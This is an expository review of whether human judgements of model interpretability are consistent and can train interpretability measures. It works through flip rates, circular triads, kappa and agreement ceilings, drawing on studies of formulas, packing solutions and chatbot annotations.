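# How consistent human judgements of model interpretability are, and whether they can supervise interpretability measures

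## What is being judged, and what it means for judgements to be consistent

In machine learning, a model is any rule that a computer has fitted to data to predict something, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. A model's interpretability is how well a person can understand how it turns inputs into outputs. Lenders, doctors and regulators often want models they can read, so researchers have tried to make computers search for readable models as well as accurate ones. To do this, the computer needs a score that it can try to improve. An interpretability measure is a rule or trained program that gives a model such a score, which is meant to reflect the model's interpretability.

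One way to build an interpretability measure is to show people many pairs of models, ask which model in each pair is easier to understand, and train a program to predict their answers. The answers limit how good the program can be. The same person may choose differently a week later, two people may disagree, and a model that looks easy to understand may mislead its readers. Most evidence on these problems comes from small studies of models that fit on a screen.

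### The models that people compare

Four kinds of model recur in this research. A formula computes the output from the inputs by mathematical operations. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to the next question or to a prediction. A rule list is an ordered set of if-then statements, and the first one that applies determines the prediction. A scorecard gives points for each condition a case meets and compares the total with a threshold.

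*How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) works through a small example about credit-card default using three facts about an applicant: utilization (the share of available credit in use), months in employment, and age. The formula and the scorecard below come from the paper, and the tree and the rule list restate the scorecard.

| Kind of model | Example |
|---|---|
| Formula | Score = c × utilization^1.4 × (months employed)^−0.9 × age^−0.4, where c is a positive constant |
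| Scorecard | 5 points for high utilization, 3 for short employment, 1 for low age; flag the applicant at 6 points or more |
| Decision tree | High utilization? If no, pass. If yes: short employment? If yes, flag. If no: low age? If yes, flag; if no, pass |
| Rule list | If utilization is not high, pass. Otherwise, if employment is short, flag. Otherwise, if age is low, flag. Otherwise, pass |

The scorecard, the tree and the rule list flag the same applicants. An applicant without high utilization can collect at most 4 points, while one with high utilization needs only one of the other conditions to reach 6. Someone who finds the tree easier than the scorecard is therefore reacting to how the model is written.

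None of these forms guarantees that a person can follow the model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep enough tree or an unwieldy enough rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lumadjeng and colleagues, for example, started from a loan-default formula that multiplies 42 features together, which is cumbersome to read even though every part of it is visible.

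### Two formulas and two defensible answers

Much of the work on learning from human judgements uses symbolic regression, which fits data with an explicit mathematical formula and searches for the form of that formula as well as its numbers. The search is often genetic programming, which improves a population of formulas by repeated variation and selection. Suppose that such a search has returned two formulas that fit the same data about equally well:

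- the long sum: y = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₃ + x₄ − 5
- the nested logarithm: y = x₂ × ln(ln x₁)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the power to which the number e (about 2.718) must be raised to give its argument.

A reader who picks the long sum can point out that each input has a separate and constant effect. Raising x₁ by one, for example, always adds 3, and the calculation needs only school arithmetic. The nested logarithm is undefined when x₁ is 1 or less and changes sign at x₁ = e, which few people would notice at a glance.

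A reader who picks the nested logarithm can reply that it has two inputs to keep in mind instead of four, and no coefficients. Its output is proportional to x₂, and the other factor changes little once x₁ is large, rising from about 1.1 when x₁ is 20 to about 1.8 when x₁ is 400. The two readers weigh different properties of the formulas, and neither has made a mistake.

Real comparisons are sometimes much easier than this. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) show a screen from their system with a complicated formula of 19 parts beside one of 6. The screen also displayed the size of each formula, which may have nudged users towards the smaller one. Size doesn't help with the pair that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) constructed in *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity*. Their two formulas have the same length and similar accuracy,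 but one contains the nested expression sin(sin(cot(x))) while the other adds up simpler functions.

### Proxy, judgement and performance

Researchers use the word "interpretability" for three things that need separate names. One is a proxy, a property computed from the model alone. The most common proxy for a formula is its size, which is the number of variables, constants and operations in it. The long sum has 15 parts and the nested logarithm has 5, so the nested logarithm is much more interpretable by this measure.

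Another proxy reverses the order. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, fitted this score to survey answers from 334 respondents:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × consecutive nestings of non-arithmetic operations

The long sum has seven operations, all arithmetic, and scores 72.6. The nested logarithm has three operations, two of them non-arithmetic, and scores 65.3 if its logarithm inside a logarithm counts as one nesting. People's answers set the coefficients, but after that the score can be computed from the formula alone, and a search program can use it as it would use size.

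A judgement is what a person says about a model, such as that it is easier than another or deserves four out of five, while performance is what the person can do with the model. In the same survey, Virgolin and colleagues gave people the formula (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14), told them that x₁ was 8 and x₂ was 6.28, and offered four possible outputs, of which −41 was correct. This question tests simulatability, which is how well a person can work out a model's output for a given input by following the model. Other questions were about how a formula behaved as one variable moved through an interval, for instance whether the output stayed bounded.

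Performance also depends on the task. With inputs of 20, 3, 2 and 1, most adults can work out in their heads that the long sum is 54, but they need a calculator to find that the nested logarithm is about 3.3. The nested logarithm is easier if the task is to say by what factor the output changes when x₂ doubles, because they can see immediately that the answer is two, whereas for the long sum it depends on all the other inputs.

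These distinctions go back to two early papers. Lipton argued that interpretability is several ideas under one name, and separated simulatability from decomposability (whether each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation) and from algorithmic transparency (whether people understand the training procedure). Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, classified ways of evaluating interpretability. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a proxy instead of people, human-grounded evaluation uses people on simplified tasks, and application-grounded evaluation uses people doing the real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Among the simplified tasks, they listed forced choice between two explanations, which asks people for a judgement, separately from forward simulation, which measures their performance at predicting the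 model's output.

Later work has not always separated how well people perform with a model from what they say about it, or from proxies for either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 study that adopts Lipton's categories, defines simulatability by what a person can calculate, but ensures it for decision trees by capping their depth, which is a proxy. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence in them, so their score mixes performance with self-assessment. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, wrote of optimising for human preferences but recorded how long people took to predict a model's output. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), a study with 25 participants, separates the measures more cleanly by reporting task accuracy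 alongside self-reported ease and confidence.

### How researchers collect judgements

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two models and chooses the one that is easier to understand. Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues preferred this format in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (2024) because ranking more than two models at a time would take considerably more effort, and people may find it hard to score a single model from one to ten. However, the choice doesn't show how strong the preference is. Someone who very slightly prefers a long sum to nested logarithms gives the same answer as someone who finds the logarithms unreadable. If there is no "equally easy" option, an indifferent person has to pick one anyway, and may seem inconsistent by picking the other when the pair is shown again.

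In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge solutions to packing problems, rather than predictive models. The 73 participants in the main analysis saw two equally good ways of fitting items into bins and answered "Which of the two solutions do you find easier to understand?" They could choose definitely left, slightly left, slightly right or definitely right. Two of the 25 trials showed identical solutions, to catch people who were not paying attention, and three linked trials tested whether a person's choices formed a coherent order.

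Checks of this kind take time. Ten formulas make 45 pairs. If the answers are coherent, 22 well-chosen comparisons are enough to sort them, but skipping the rest means missing any contradictions they might have revealed.

On a rating scale, people score each model separately. Lumadjeng and colleagues used a five-point scale for ease of understanding. Ratings allow ties and show roughly how large a difference is, but two people may give a model different scores only because they use the scale differently. A ranking, in which a person puts a set of models in order, avoids this problem but doesn't show how large the differences are. Neither format can reveal circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because scores and ranks always produce an order, even if the person didn't have one.

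The wording of the question matters in every format. Virgolin and colleagues described users of their 2021 system as choosing the "less complex" of two models, but the on-screen instruction was to select the "more interpretable" one. A user could easily think the nested logarithm less complex and the long sum more interpretable. Lumadjeng and colleagues asked people for ratings of ease and then, separately, which form they would prefer for practical use, and those answers could differ too.

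### Four questions about consistency

To call judgements consistent can mean any of four things:

- One person gives the same answer twice, and that person's answers form a coherent order. Such an order has transitivity: someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. The flip rate is the probability that an answer contradicts the person's own underlying order.
- Different people give the same answer. Researchers often report this as kappa, agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement.
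- The answer survives a change of setting, such as a different task, a different subject matter or another way of displaying the model.
- The answer tracks understanding, so that people perform better with the model they call easier.

Any of these can hold while others fail. For example, if one reader always picks the shorter formula and another always picks the one with fewer logarithms, each follows a fixed rule, but they disagree every time on the running example.

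People can also agree about every pair of formulas without their preferences forming a coherent order. For example, everyone might compare formulas on size, number of inputs and number of logarithms, and prefer whichever is lower on at least two of the three. They would then prefer the nested logarithm to the long sum, because it is smaller and has fewer inputs. The formula x₁³ − 4x₁² + 6x₁ + ln x₁ − 7 has 18 parts, one input and one logarithm. They would prefer it to the nested logarithm, because it has fewer inputs and logarithms, but they would prefer the long sum to it, because the long sum is smaller and has fewer logarithms. These preferences form a cycle, even though everyone agrees and applies the rule carefully.

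People can agree on a judgement and repeat it over time, yet change it when the setting changes. A class of students might all choose the long sum every week when the inputs are bare symbols. If they then learn that x₃ and x₄ are quantities they have never heard of, they may all switch to the nested logarithm, which uses neither. Conversely, an evenly divided class may split the same way in every setting.

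Judgements can be consistent in all these ways without tracking understanding. The students might unanimously choose the long sum under every condition and still do worse with it on the question about doubling x₂. Conversely, a reader who is fluent in logarithms and one who is not may choose different formulas and each perform better with their own choice, so their judgements track understanding even though they disagree completely. In the study by Lumadjeng and colleagues, with 36 respondents, judgements varied but performance hardly did. Between 92 and 100 per cent of answers were correct for all four forms of the same model, yet people rated the simplified rules as easier than the formula, and finance professionals and AI researchers favoured different forms for practical use.

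### The argument for human supervision

The case for training an interpretability measure on people's answers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Interpretability depends on the reader.
2. Proxies computed from the model alone miss part of it.
3. People can recognise interpretability when they see it.
4. Therefore, people's answers can train a measure of it.

Few researchers in this area dispute that a model's interpretability depends partly on who reads it. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesized that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one. Lage and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones, which also counts against tree size as a proxy for interpretability. Their own simulations compared four proxies, including the number of nodes in a tree and the average path length. The best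 model by one proxy sometimes ranked far down by another, so the proxies cannot all be right, though one of them may be right for a given task.

The evidence bears most on the third premise. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that evaluations of interpretability largely relied on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". They considered this reasonable as a first test but too loose to settle whether one kind of model is more interpretable than another. Virgolin and colleagues based their 2021 system on it. They chose not to define interpretability and assumed only that a user who compares two models can choose the more interpretable one. Nadizar and colleagues made the stronger assumption that each user has a personal numerical measure, even if they cannot write it down, which cannot be true of a person whose preferences are circular.

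A project's goal determines how much of the third premise it needs. A program can learn one person's measure only if that person mostly gives the same answers when asked again and those answers mostly fit a single ranking. Learning one measure for everyone also requires people to agree. The first premise weakens the conclusion here, because the more interpretability depends on the reader, the less well one reader's answers predict another's. Using the measure on new problems requires judgements that still hold on those problems. Unless the answers track understanding, the program learns what people like the look of. Lipton gave a related warning about explanations that are added to a model after training. Developers who optimise them to placate subjective demands may end up with explanations that are plausible but misleading.

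## Whether one person's judgements agree with each other

One person's answers can be inconsistent in two ways. They lack repeatability if the person chooses differently when shown the same pair again, and they lack transitivity if no single ranking fits all of them.

Repeatability and transitivity can each hold without the other. Someone who always picks the shorter formula on Monday and the one with fewer logarithms on Friday gives transitive answers on both days but will reverse some of Monday's answers. Someone who follows the two-out-of-three rule on size, inputs and logarithms will repeat every answer but can still produce a cycle. Researchers therefore need repeated pairs to measure repeatability and linked pairs to measure transitivity.

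### Circular triads

The shortest test of transitivity is a triad, in which a person compares three models two at a time. Each of the three comparisons has two possible answers, so there are eight possible patterns. Six of them are consistent with a ranking of the three models. The other two are circular triads, in which the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse of all three. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer will therefore produce a transitive triad 75 per cent of the time.

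Most guessers pass on a single triad, so one triad is weak evidence about one person. Comparing every pair among ten models gives much stronger evidence. The ten models form 120 triads, of which a guesser will average 30 circular ones, so somebody with only ten circular triads is almost certainly not guessing. The number of circular triads is 120 minus the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over the ten models, where w is the number of comparisons that a model won.

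### Judgements of packing solutions

Pegler and colleagues tested transitivity with one triad of packing solutions per person. The solutions were not trained models, but the study is relevant because participants answered the usual question about pairs of equally good solutions under unusually careful conditions.

Each problem had four to six bins of fixed capacity and seven to nine items of fixed size, and the aim was to pack items with the largest possible total size. The researchers used an exploratory study with 73 people in 2024 to refine their metrics. They then preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before running the main study in November 2025 with 73 new people from an online recruitment platform. Participants solved seven problems themselves, with feedback, before they judged any pairs.

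Three metrics described how complex a solution was:

- Heuristic-related complexity is the distance from a greedy solution, which fills the largest bin first and always adds the largest item that fits. Suppose the bins hold 100 and 60 and the items measure 60, 50 and 40. The greedy solution puts 60 and 40 in the large bin and 50 in the small one, and scores 0. Putting 50 and 40 in the large bin and 60 in the small one also packs everything, but it scores 4, because two assignments have to go and two new ones have to replace them.
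- Compositional complexity measures how unusual the contents of the bins are under a statistical model of the number of items, their relative sizes and the empty space. Nearly full and nearly empty bins count as ordinary, and half-full ones as unusual.
- Visual-order complexity measures how far the bins and items on the screen depart from being sorted by size.

To check that people were not simply choosing a neat shape, the researchers also recorded diagonal dissimilarity, which is how far the dots in the chart of assignments stray from a diagonal line. Each odds ratio below is the factor by which the odds of choosing a solution change when it is one standard deviation more complex than its rival. A value under 1 means people favoured the simpler solution.

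| Metric | Exploratory study (95% interval) | Preregistered study (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic-related complexity | 0.67 (0.59–0.77) | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) |
| Compositional complexity | 0.86 (0.78–0.95) | 0.79 (0.70–0.90) |
| Visual-order complexity | 0.59 (0.51–0.68) | 0.69 (0.62–0.77) |
| Diagonal dissimilarity (control) | 0.81 (0.71–0.91) | 0.97 (0.86–1.09) |

People favoured the simpler solution on all three metrics in both studies, although the researchers refitted the compositional metric between the studies, using the choices of participants in the exploratory study. For each extra item in a bin, the metric's item-count term added 3.8 to the bin's score before the refit and about 0.04 after it.

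The effects were modest. When the two solutions did not differ in complexity, the fitted model predicted that participants would choose the right-hand one 45 per cent of the time. One standard deviation of extra visual disorder lowered that probability by 8.8 percentage points, and the same increase in the other two metrics lowered it by 7.6 and 5.7 points. Together, the solution properties explained 8.3 per cent of the variance in answers, or 20.1 per cent once the analysis allowed for differences between participants.

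In the transitivity test, all 73 participants saw the same three solutions to one problem, the ones with the lowest, middle and highest compositional complexity among that problem's solutions. Of these participants, 64 gave transitive answers and 9 gave circular ones. Pegler and colleagues treated the transitive share, 0.877, as a ceiling on the variance that properties of the solutions could explain. Because the share of variance explained, 0.083, was far below that ceiling, they concluded that a substantial part of the remaining variation might be systematic rather than noise.

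### What nine circular triads imply

The coherent share of 88 per cent is only 13 percentage points above the 75 per cent expected from guessing. It still shows that the participants were not all guessing, because 73 people answering at random would produce nine or fewer circular triads only about six times in a thousand. The exploratory study, in which 58 people gave transitive answers and 13 gave circular ones, was less clear, because a group of guessers would do at least that well about one time in eight.

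The counts also allow a rough estimate of the flip rate, which Pegler and colleagues did not make. Suppose that a person's underlying order is A, then B, then C, and that each answer contradicts it with probability e, independently of the others. A circular triad can then arise in two ways:

- Only the answer about A and C flips, which has probability e(1 − e)².
- The answers about A and B and about B and C both flip, while the one about A and C does not, which has probability e²(1 − e).

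The sum is e(1 − e)[(1 − e) + e], which simplifies to e(1 − e). Setting this equal to 9/73, or 0.123, gives a flip rate of about 14 per cent, which is the share of answers that would contradict the person's own order. Because the sample is small, sampling error alone means the rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 32 per cent. The exploratory counts give 24 per cent, with a range from 13 per cent to 50 per cent, the rate expected from pure guessing.

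The estimate assumes that the transitivity check counted only the direction of each answer. Neither the paper nor its supplement specifies whether the check also distinguished "slightly" from "definitely". Under a stricter rule, someone who definitely preferred A to B and B to C but only slightly preferred A to C might have failed. Some of the nine would then have failed without reversing any preference, and the true flip rate would be lower than the estimate.

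The estimate also assumes that everyone flips equally often on every pair, which probably makes it too low. If half the participants never flipped and the other half chose at random, about 12 per cent of triads would still be circular, but the average flip rate would be 25 per cent. Differences between pairs have a similar effect. If people flipped 30 per cent of the time on neighbouring solutions (A and B, or B and C) and 7 per cent of the time on the extremes (A and C), about 12 per cent of triads would again be circular, but the average flip rate would be 22 per cent.

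Some circles may come from a consistent rule rather than from random flips. A participant who followed a two-out-of-three rule could deliberately give a circular answer and would give it again. Showing the same triad twice would distinguish the two explanations, because a circle from random flips will usually disappear the second time.

Position on the screen also affected the answers. Participants chose the left-hand solution 56 per cent of the time, and 54 per cent in the exploratory study. The three linked comparisons were the same for everyone, so a person who always clicked left would have passed or failed the transitivity test only because of where the solutions were placed, which means careless answers can look consistent.

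The researchers excluded 14 of the 87 people who completed the main study with usable data, 13 of them for pressing the "Duplicated solutions" button at least twice outside the two attention checks. But two of the other trials showed the same solution twice, with its bins or items in a different order, so someone attentive enough to recognise both could have met the criterion for exclusion.

### Why the coherent share is not a ceiling

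The coherent share is a proportion of people, and explained variance is a proportion of the variation in their answers, so the first is not a ceiling on the second. If every participant answered by tossing a coin, the coherent share would be about 0.75, although no property of the solutions could explain any of the answers. If everyone followed the same circular rule without error, the coherent share would be 0, although the properties of each pair would predict every answer. If everyone ranked the solutions coherently, but half ranked them in the reverse order of the other half, the coherent share would be 1, although a single shared measure would explain nothing.

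The flip rate leads to a better limit. If an answer scores 1 when the person chooses the first solution and −1 when they choose the second, the average answer from someone whose underlying preference is for the first is 1 − 2e. If preferences are evenly split, they explain (1 − 2e)² of the variance in the answers. The estimate from the packing study puts this limit at about 0.51. (87.7 per cent is the same fraction of the way from 75 to 100.) Allowing for sampling error, the limit ranges from about 0.13 to 0.74.

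This limit applies to a program that knows each person's own order, and one set of metrics for everybody would face a lower limit wherever people differ. The comparison with 0.083 is also rough, because Pegler and colleagues measured explained variance on a hidden scale of preference behind the four answer options. Their conclusion holds at the central estimate, where most of the predictable variation is still unexplained, but at the bottom of the range there would be little left to explain.

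### Asking the same question twice

It seems that nobody has published a study measuring how often people change their answer when they see the same pair of formulas, trees or rule lists a second time. The packing study came close, because three of the pairs that each participant judged appeared twice, the second time with the bins and items of one or both solutions reordered. Pegler and colleagues do not report how often people chose the same solution again, but somebody could calculate this from their published data.

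In *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues asked 18 students and teaching assistants to rate decision trees from "very easy" to "very difficult" to comprehend, and then to compare some trees side by side. On average, the ratings and comparisons agreed. People rated trees with more leaves (end points, each giving a prediction) as harder, with a correlation of 0.95 between the number of leaves and the rating, and in a direct comparison they found a tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10. However, the paper does not check each person's ratings against that person's comparisons, so individuals may still have contradicted themselves.

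Internal consistency measures how closely people's ratings on related scales agree. It is sometimes mistaken for repeatability, which is whether people give the same ratings when asked again. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), participants used five scales to rate explanations that describe what would have to change for a model to give a different output. The ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88, where the maximum is 1, so people who liked an explanation in one respect tended to like it in the others. This doesn't show whether they would give the same ratings a week later.

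Researchers do ask that computed scores be repeatable. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) covers explanations that describe a model's workings through concepts people can recognise. It defines test-retest reliability as the correlation between two runs of the same measure. For human evaluations, its stated requirement is that different raters agree. Personalised systems offer even less opportunity to detect a change of mind. In the 2021 system by Virgolin and colleagues, each click brings up two new models, so a user who would now reverse an earlier answer normally has no chance to.

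### Repeated judgements of chatbot answers

The closest evidence on repeated judgements comes from people who judge chatbot output. Their results can be compared with the packing study using the flip rate, e. Two answers to the same question differ when exactly one is a flip, which has probability 2e(1 − e), twice the chance of a circular triad. A flip rate of 14 per cent would therefore change the answer on about a quarter of repeated pairs.

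In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to a question from their own chat history. Only one answer drew on stored personal information. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68 per cent), which corresponds to a flip rate of 20 per cent. That rate is probably somewhat too high, because moving to "about the same" also counted as a change.

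Participants repeated 34 of the 46 choices (74 per cent) in which they had first called one answer much better, but only 17 of the 29 (59 per cent) in which they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs the gap could be chance, but we would expect such a gap if people change their answers more often when two options are close. If the same is true of packing solutions, it affects most of the data, since about two thirds of the answers in the preregistered study were "slightly left" or "slightly right".

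Ratings can look more consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had eight people rate the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Each person rated three pairs again in the same session, after at least 12 other items and with the sides swapped. Across the 24 repeats, people gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point.

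This is an easier test than repeating the question after three days, and it asked about similarity rather than preference. Staying within one point is also fairly easy, since two different people did so on around 80 per cent of pairs. A one-point shift would be enough to reverse the ranking of two models whose ratings were that close. Swapping the sides was still a sensible precaution, because if a pair were shown again in the same position, a habit of clicking left would look like a stable preference.

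People's changes of mind are not always random. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored a set of texts for subjectivity. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.68, which was higher than the correlation between either annotator's first and second scores. Large changes were likely because the set deliberately included texts on which the annotators had first disagreed widely. Still, the two moved towards each other, which would not happen if each had varied independently around a fixed opinion. As people gain practice, their comparisons of models may drift in the same way, and a triad judged in a single sitting might not reveal it.

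### When there is no order to contradict

A flip rate assumes that a person has an underlying ranking of the things they judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether one always exists. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots on people's ratings and comparisons. The researchers examined 44 cases in which an annotator scored the same chatbot exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

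They attributed 25 of the 44 cases to annotators having no real preference and 14 to annotators making up a preference on the spot from whatever considerations came to mind. Of the other five, four were apparent measurement errors, such as careless reading, and one was a real but unsettled opinion. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these numbers show what inconsistency can look like but not how common it is. Few of the most widely used datasets could provide that rate, because the same person rarely scores the same output twice.

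The distinction also applies to pairs of formulas. A reader who has no view on whether the long sum is easier than the nested logarithm must still choose one, and their flip rate on this pair is 50 per cent. Another reader may see merit in both and choose the long sum three times out of four, depending on whether coefficients or logarithms come to mind first. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a preference of 75 per cent carries information and that training on it can be defensible. Only asking each reader repeatedly could show which one has a preference to learn.

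Asking a person the same question again does not show how they understand it. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so gives highly repeatable answers about something other than what the researchers intended. A participant who takes "easier to understand" to mean "shorter" would also pass every test of repeatability and transitivity. Pegler and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have read the question differently from one another, and that their design cannot fully separate interpretability from superficial preference.

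## Whether different people agree on which model is easier to understand

Few studies of formulas, trees or rules report how often different people choose the same model from a pair. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pairs of formulas. The packing study and a survey about credit and fraud rules help explain why people disagree.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose that two judges compare the same 100 pairs of formulas and agree on 80 of them. Kappa compares this figure with the agreement that chance would produce:

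kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each gave each answer in the same overall proportion but ignored the formulas. The table shows two ways the judges could reach 80 per cent agreement.

| | Balanced answers | Lopsided answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the shorter formula | 40 | 80 |
| Both choose the longer formula | 40 | 0 |
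| Only judge 1 chooses the shorter | 10 | 10 |
| Only judge 2 chooses the shorter | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the lopsided case, each judge picks the shorter formula in 90 of the 100 pairs. Two people who did this at random would agree on about 82 pairs. The judges agree on 80, so kappa is slightly negative even though they agree on most pairs.

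Kappa treats a shared preference for short formulas as chance agreement, which is a problem for anyone training an interpretability measure, because the measure should learn that preference. The result also depends on how the researcher labels the answers. If the labels are "left" and "right" instead of "shorter" and "longer", and the shorter formula appears equally often on each side, both judges will choose "left" about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50 per cent, and the same answers give a kappa of 0.60.

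Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two judges. It averages agreement over all pairs of judges and estimates chance agreement from all their answers combined.

### Formulas matched for length and accuracy

Yu and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether people favour formulas that are numerically stable. A computer that works to a fixed number of digits rounds the result of every operation, and some formulas magnify these small errors enormously. The Effective Information Criterion (EIC) measures how much. It follows the errors through the formula with one rule, applied to each operation in turn:

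s² = 1 + the sum, over the operation's inputs, of c² × (the input's own s²)

Here s is the size of the accumulated error, measured in single rounding errors. The 1 is the rounding error of the operation itself, and c is the ratio of the percentage change in the operation's result to a small percentage change in that input. Variables and constants start with s = 1. The EIC is the base-10 logarithm of the largest s in the formula, after averaging s² over the data. An EIC of 2 means the worst step loses about two significant digits.

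For example, ln(eˣ) always equals x, but the two expressions can have different EICs. When x is around 100, a change of 0.01 per cent in x changes eˣ by about 1 per cent, so c is 100 and the EIC of ln(eˣ) is about 2, while the EIC of x on its own is 0. In the running example, with inputs of 20, 3, 2 and 1, the long sum has an EIC of about 0.5 and the nested logarithm about 0.3. If x₁ falls to 3, both rise to about 1, because terms in the long sum nearly cancel and the outer logarithm comes close to zero. The EIC barely separates the two formulas with either set of inputs.

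The pairs in the experiment were much further apart in EIC. Yu and colleagues selected 172 pairs of formulas that search programs had found for 19 datasets with one or two inputs. The formulas in a pair differed by at most 2 symbols in length and at most 0.02 in R², the share of variation in the data that a formula explains. Their EICs differed by at least 2, so one formula magnified rounding errors at least a hundred times as much as the other. Among the pairs that met these limits, Yu and colleagues favoured those with the largest EIC gaps.

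The 108 volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Each received ten random pairs of formulas and used their knowledge and intuition to choose the one they found more interpretable in each pair. They saw a plot and description of the data and the length and accuracy of both formulas, but not the EIC. They chose the more stable formula in 69.8 per cent of valid answers. Agreement between volunteers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.37.

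The researchers collected 1,080 answers and discarded those from people who finished in under 60 seconds. The main text reports 870 valid answers, but the appendix reports 840. Both are multiples of ten, so the exclusions may have removed whole participants, which would leave 87 or 84 people. The published 95 per cent interval for the preference, 67 to 73 per cent, treats every answer as independent. But about five people judged each pair, and they tended to agree, so roughly 65 to 75 per cent would be more realistic.

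The kappa of 0.37 applies to pairs of formulas that differ greatly in stability but hardly at all in length. People would probably agree less about formulas with similar EICs, and they might agree more if one formula were obviously longer. *Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths* (2020) reports an older experiment on text that shows how much contrast can matter. Five annotators compared explanations written by different programs. Kappa was about 0.43 for how reasonable and how informative the explanations were, but only 0.25 for fluency. The researchers attributed the lower figure to one of the rival programs also writing fluently.

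### The agreement ceiling

When judges disagree, no single measure can match all of their answers. The agreement ceiling is the highest accuracy one shared measure can reach. Yu and colleagues did not calculate it, but their kappa is enough to bound it.

For a given pair, let q be the share of people who choose the more popular formula. A shared measure gives one answer per pair, so the best it can do is to choose the popular formula and match a share q of the answers. Two people picked at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Both quantities are simpler in terms of the winning margin, d = 2q − 1:

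- the best measure matches (1 + d)/2 of the answers;
- two people agree with probability (1 + d²)/2.

If chance agreement is 50 per cent, a kappa of 0.37 means that two people agree 0.5 + 0.37 × 0.5 = 68.5 per cent of the time. The average of d² over the pairs is therefore 0.37. The average of d is unknown, but it must be between 0.37 and 0.61, the square root of 0.37, so the ceiling is between 68.5 and 80.4 per cent.

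At the low end, everyone agrees on 37 per cent of the pairs and people split evenly on the rest. At the high end, people split 80 to 20 on every pair. Two judges agree equally often in both cases, but a shared measure can match individual judgements much more often in the second.

Yu and colleagues do not specify how they labelled the answers when they calculated kappa. If the labels were "more stable" and "less stable", chance agreement would come from the observed split of about 70 to 30, and the range would be higher.

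| | Chance agreement of 50% | Chance agreement from the 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|
| Chance agreement | 50.0% | 57.8% |
| How often two people agree | 68.5% | 73.4% |
| Lowest possible ceiling | 68.5% | 73.4% |
| Highest possible ceiling | 80.4% | 84.2% |

The 68.5 per cent in the first column is slightly too low to be possible. Always choosing the more stable formula matched 69.8 per cent of the answers, and the best shared measure must match at least that many.

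The choice of column affects what the experiment implies about the EIC. The EIC might already be as good as any shared measure could be for these pairs on the first calculation, but it falls at least 3.6 percentage points short on the second. If the share of people who prefer the more stable formula follows a beta distribution across pairs, the highest accuracy a shared measure could reach is about 77 per cent on the first calculation and 80 per cent on the second. An accuracy of 70 per cent should therefore be compared with a maximum near 80 per cent rather than 100. Sampling error in kappa, probably about 0.08 in either direction, could move these limits by 3 or 4 percentage points.

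The ceiling applies only to matching individual answers. A shared measure could still match the majority's choice on every pair, which may be enough for a search program.

Kappa shows only that people agree, and they may agree for reasons other than the one Yu and colleagues inferred, which was that the EIC captures an objective quality that people recognise. If each person had chosen the more stable formula 69.8 per cent of the time, whatever the pair, two people would have agreed on 57.8 per cent of pairs. They agreed on 68.5 or 73.4 per cent, so something about the particular pairs also moved them in the same direction. Assuming the same smooth variation, a majority would have preferred the less stable formula in a fifth to a quarter of the pairs, and those majorities would have been responding to something other than stability.

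### Noise or lasting differences

Two people may disagree because they have different preferences, or because they share a preference and one of them made a mistake. Either way, the disagreement sets the same limit on how well a single measure can match their answers. If the disagreement comes from mistakes, collecting more answers will reveal a ranking that everyone shares. If people have lasting differences, a separate measure for each person could exceed that limit.

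The formula experiment fits both explanations. If everyone had the same underlying order and a flip rate of e, two people would agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). The observed agreement would require a flip rate of 20 per cent on the first calculation and 16 per cent on the second. Both rates are within the range of 7 to 32 per cent that the circular triads in the packing study allow. Participants saw each of their ten pairs only once, so the data cannot show whether they would have answered differently a second time.

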